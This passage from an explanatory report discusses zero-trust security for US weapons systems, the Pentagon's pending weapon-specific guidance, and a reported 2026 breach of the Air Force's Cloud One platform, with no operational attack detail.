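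One good reason to treat weapons separately is that zero trust works partly by refusing suspicious requests, and a refusal can do as much damage as an attack. Randy Resnick, a senior Pentagon adviser on zero trust, made this point about water and power systems, which operators cannot simply shut down during an attack. He called such a shutdown "a denial of service on yourself", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025).

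The same applies even more to a launcher. If its computers exchanged 1,000 messages a second and the checks wrongly rejected one in a million (both figures are invented), they would reject a genuine message about every 17 minutes. Resending it would usually solve the problem, but there might not be time in the last second before a launch. Designers could apply full checks when someone logs in, loads software or changes the rules of engagement, and use faster checks on the messages between radar and launcher.

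The Pentagon promised weapon-specific guidance, but it is unclear whether that guidance exists. Resnick expected a new zero-trust strategy covering weapons to come out around March 2026. He had tentative deadlines of fiscal 2030 and 2033 for operational technology, while those for weapons were still being prepared. In April 2026, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, published a guide to zero trust for operational technology with the Pentagon and other departments. The Pentagon's chief information officer mentioned "interconnected weapon systems" in the announcement, but the guide is for owners of operational technology in general.

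A weapon-specific counterpart does not appear to be public. The Pentagon may have issued one privately, because publishing a list of the checks inside a fire-control computer would help attackers. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, December 2026) reported that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware.

### The Cloud One breach

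A breach reported in November 2026 shows that zero trust can fail even on the ordinary networks for which the Pentagon designed it. Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform, has a zero-trust design. Hackers broke into it, according to three people quoted in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Air Force would not comment, and Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they stole anything.

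Two of the programs on Cloud One relate to weapons. Cloud-Based Command and Control combines data from air-defence radars across North America, and another program tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. One source said that the intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administrators use to manage the rest. This access is serious because someone who can change the platform's settings may be able to change who passes its checks.

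Another anonymous source gave a much milder account, telling the Associated Press that the breach was "a minor nuisance" that affected no classified or mission-critical systems (*Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if the intruders reached the control plane but did little with it. The Associated Press' source dated the intrusion to early 2026, while Reuters' sources said that the Air Force discovered it about a month before the report. If both are right, the hackers had access for more than half a year before anyone noticed.

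No public evidence suggests that they altered a radar track. If they had, commanders might have seen a false picture of the sky, but fighter pilots and missile batteries would still have had their own radar to check it against. Reading the munitions data would have been easier and could have shown an enemy where American missiles were running low.

John Kindervag, who devised zero trust, told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, that such failures are always caused by a mistake in the policy that the system enforces. He was speaking generally, not specifically about Cloud One. He complained that many people in government treat zero trust as a checklist instead of a strategy. His defence is hard to test, because any breach can count as a failure of policy rather than of the idea. But it fits GAO's finding that weapons could satisfy a requirement for access control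 and still let an ordinary user log in as an administrator.

In response to the breach, the Air Force blocked updates to programs already running on Cloud One, so its staff could not install fixes while software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.
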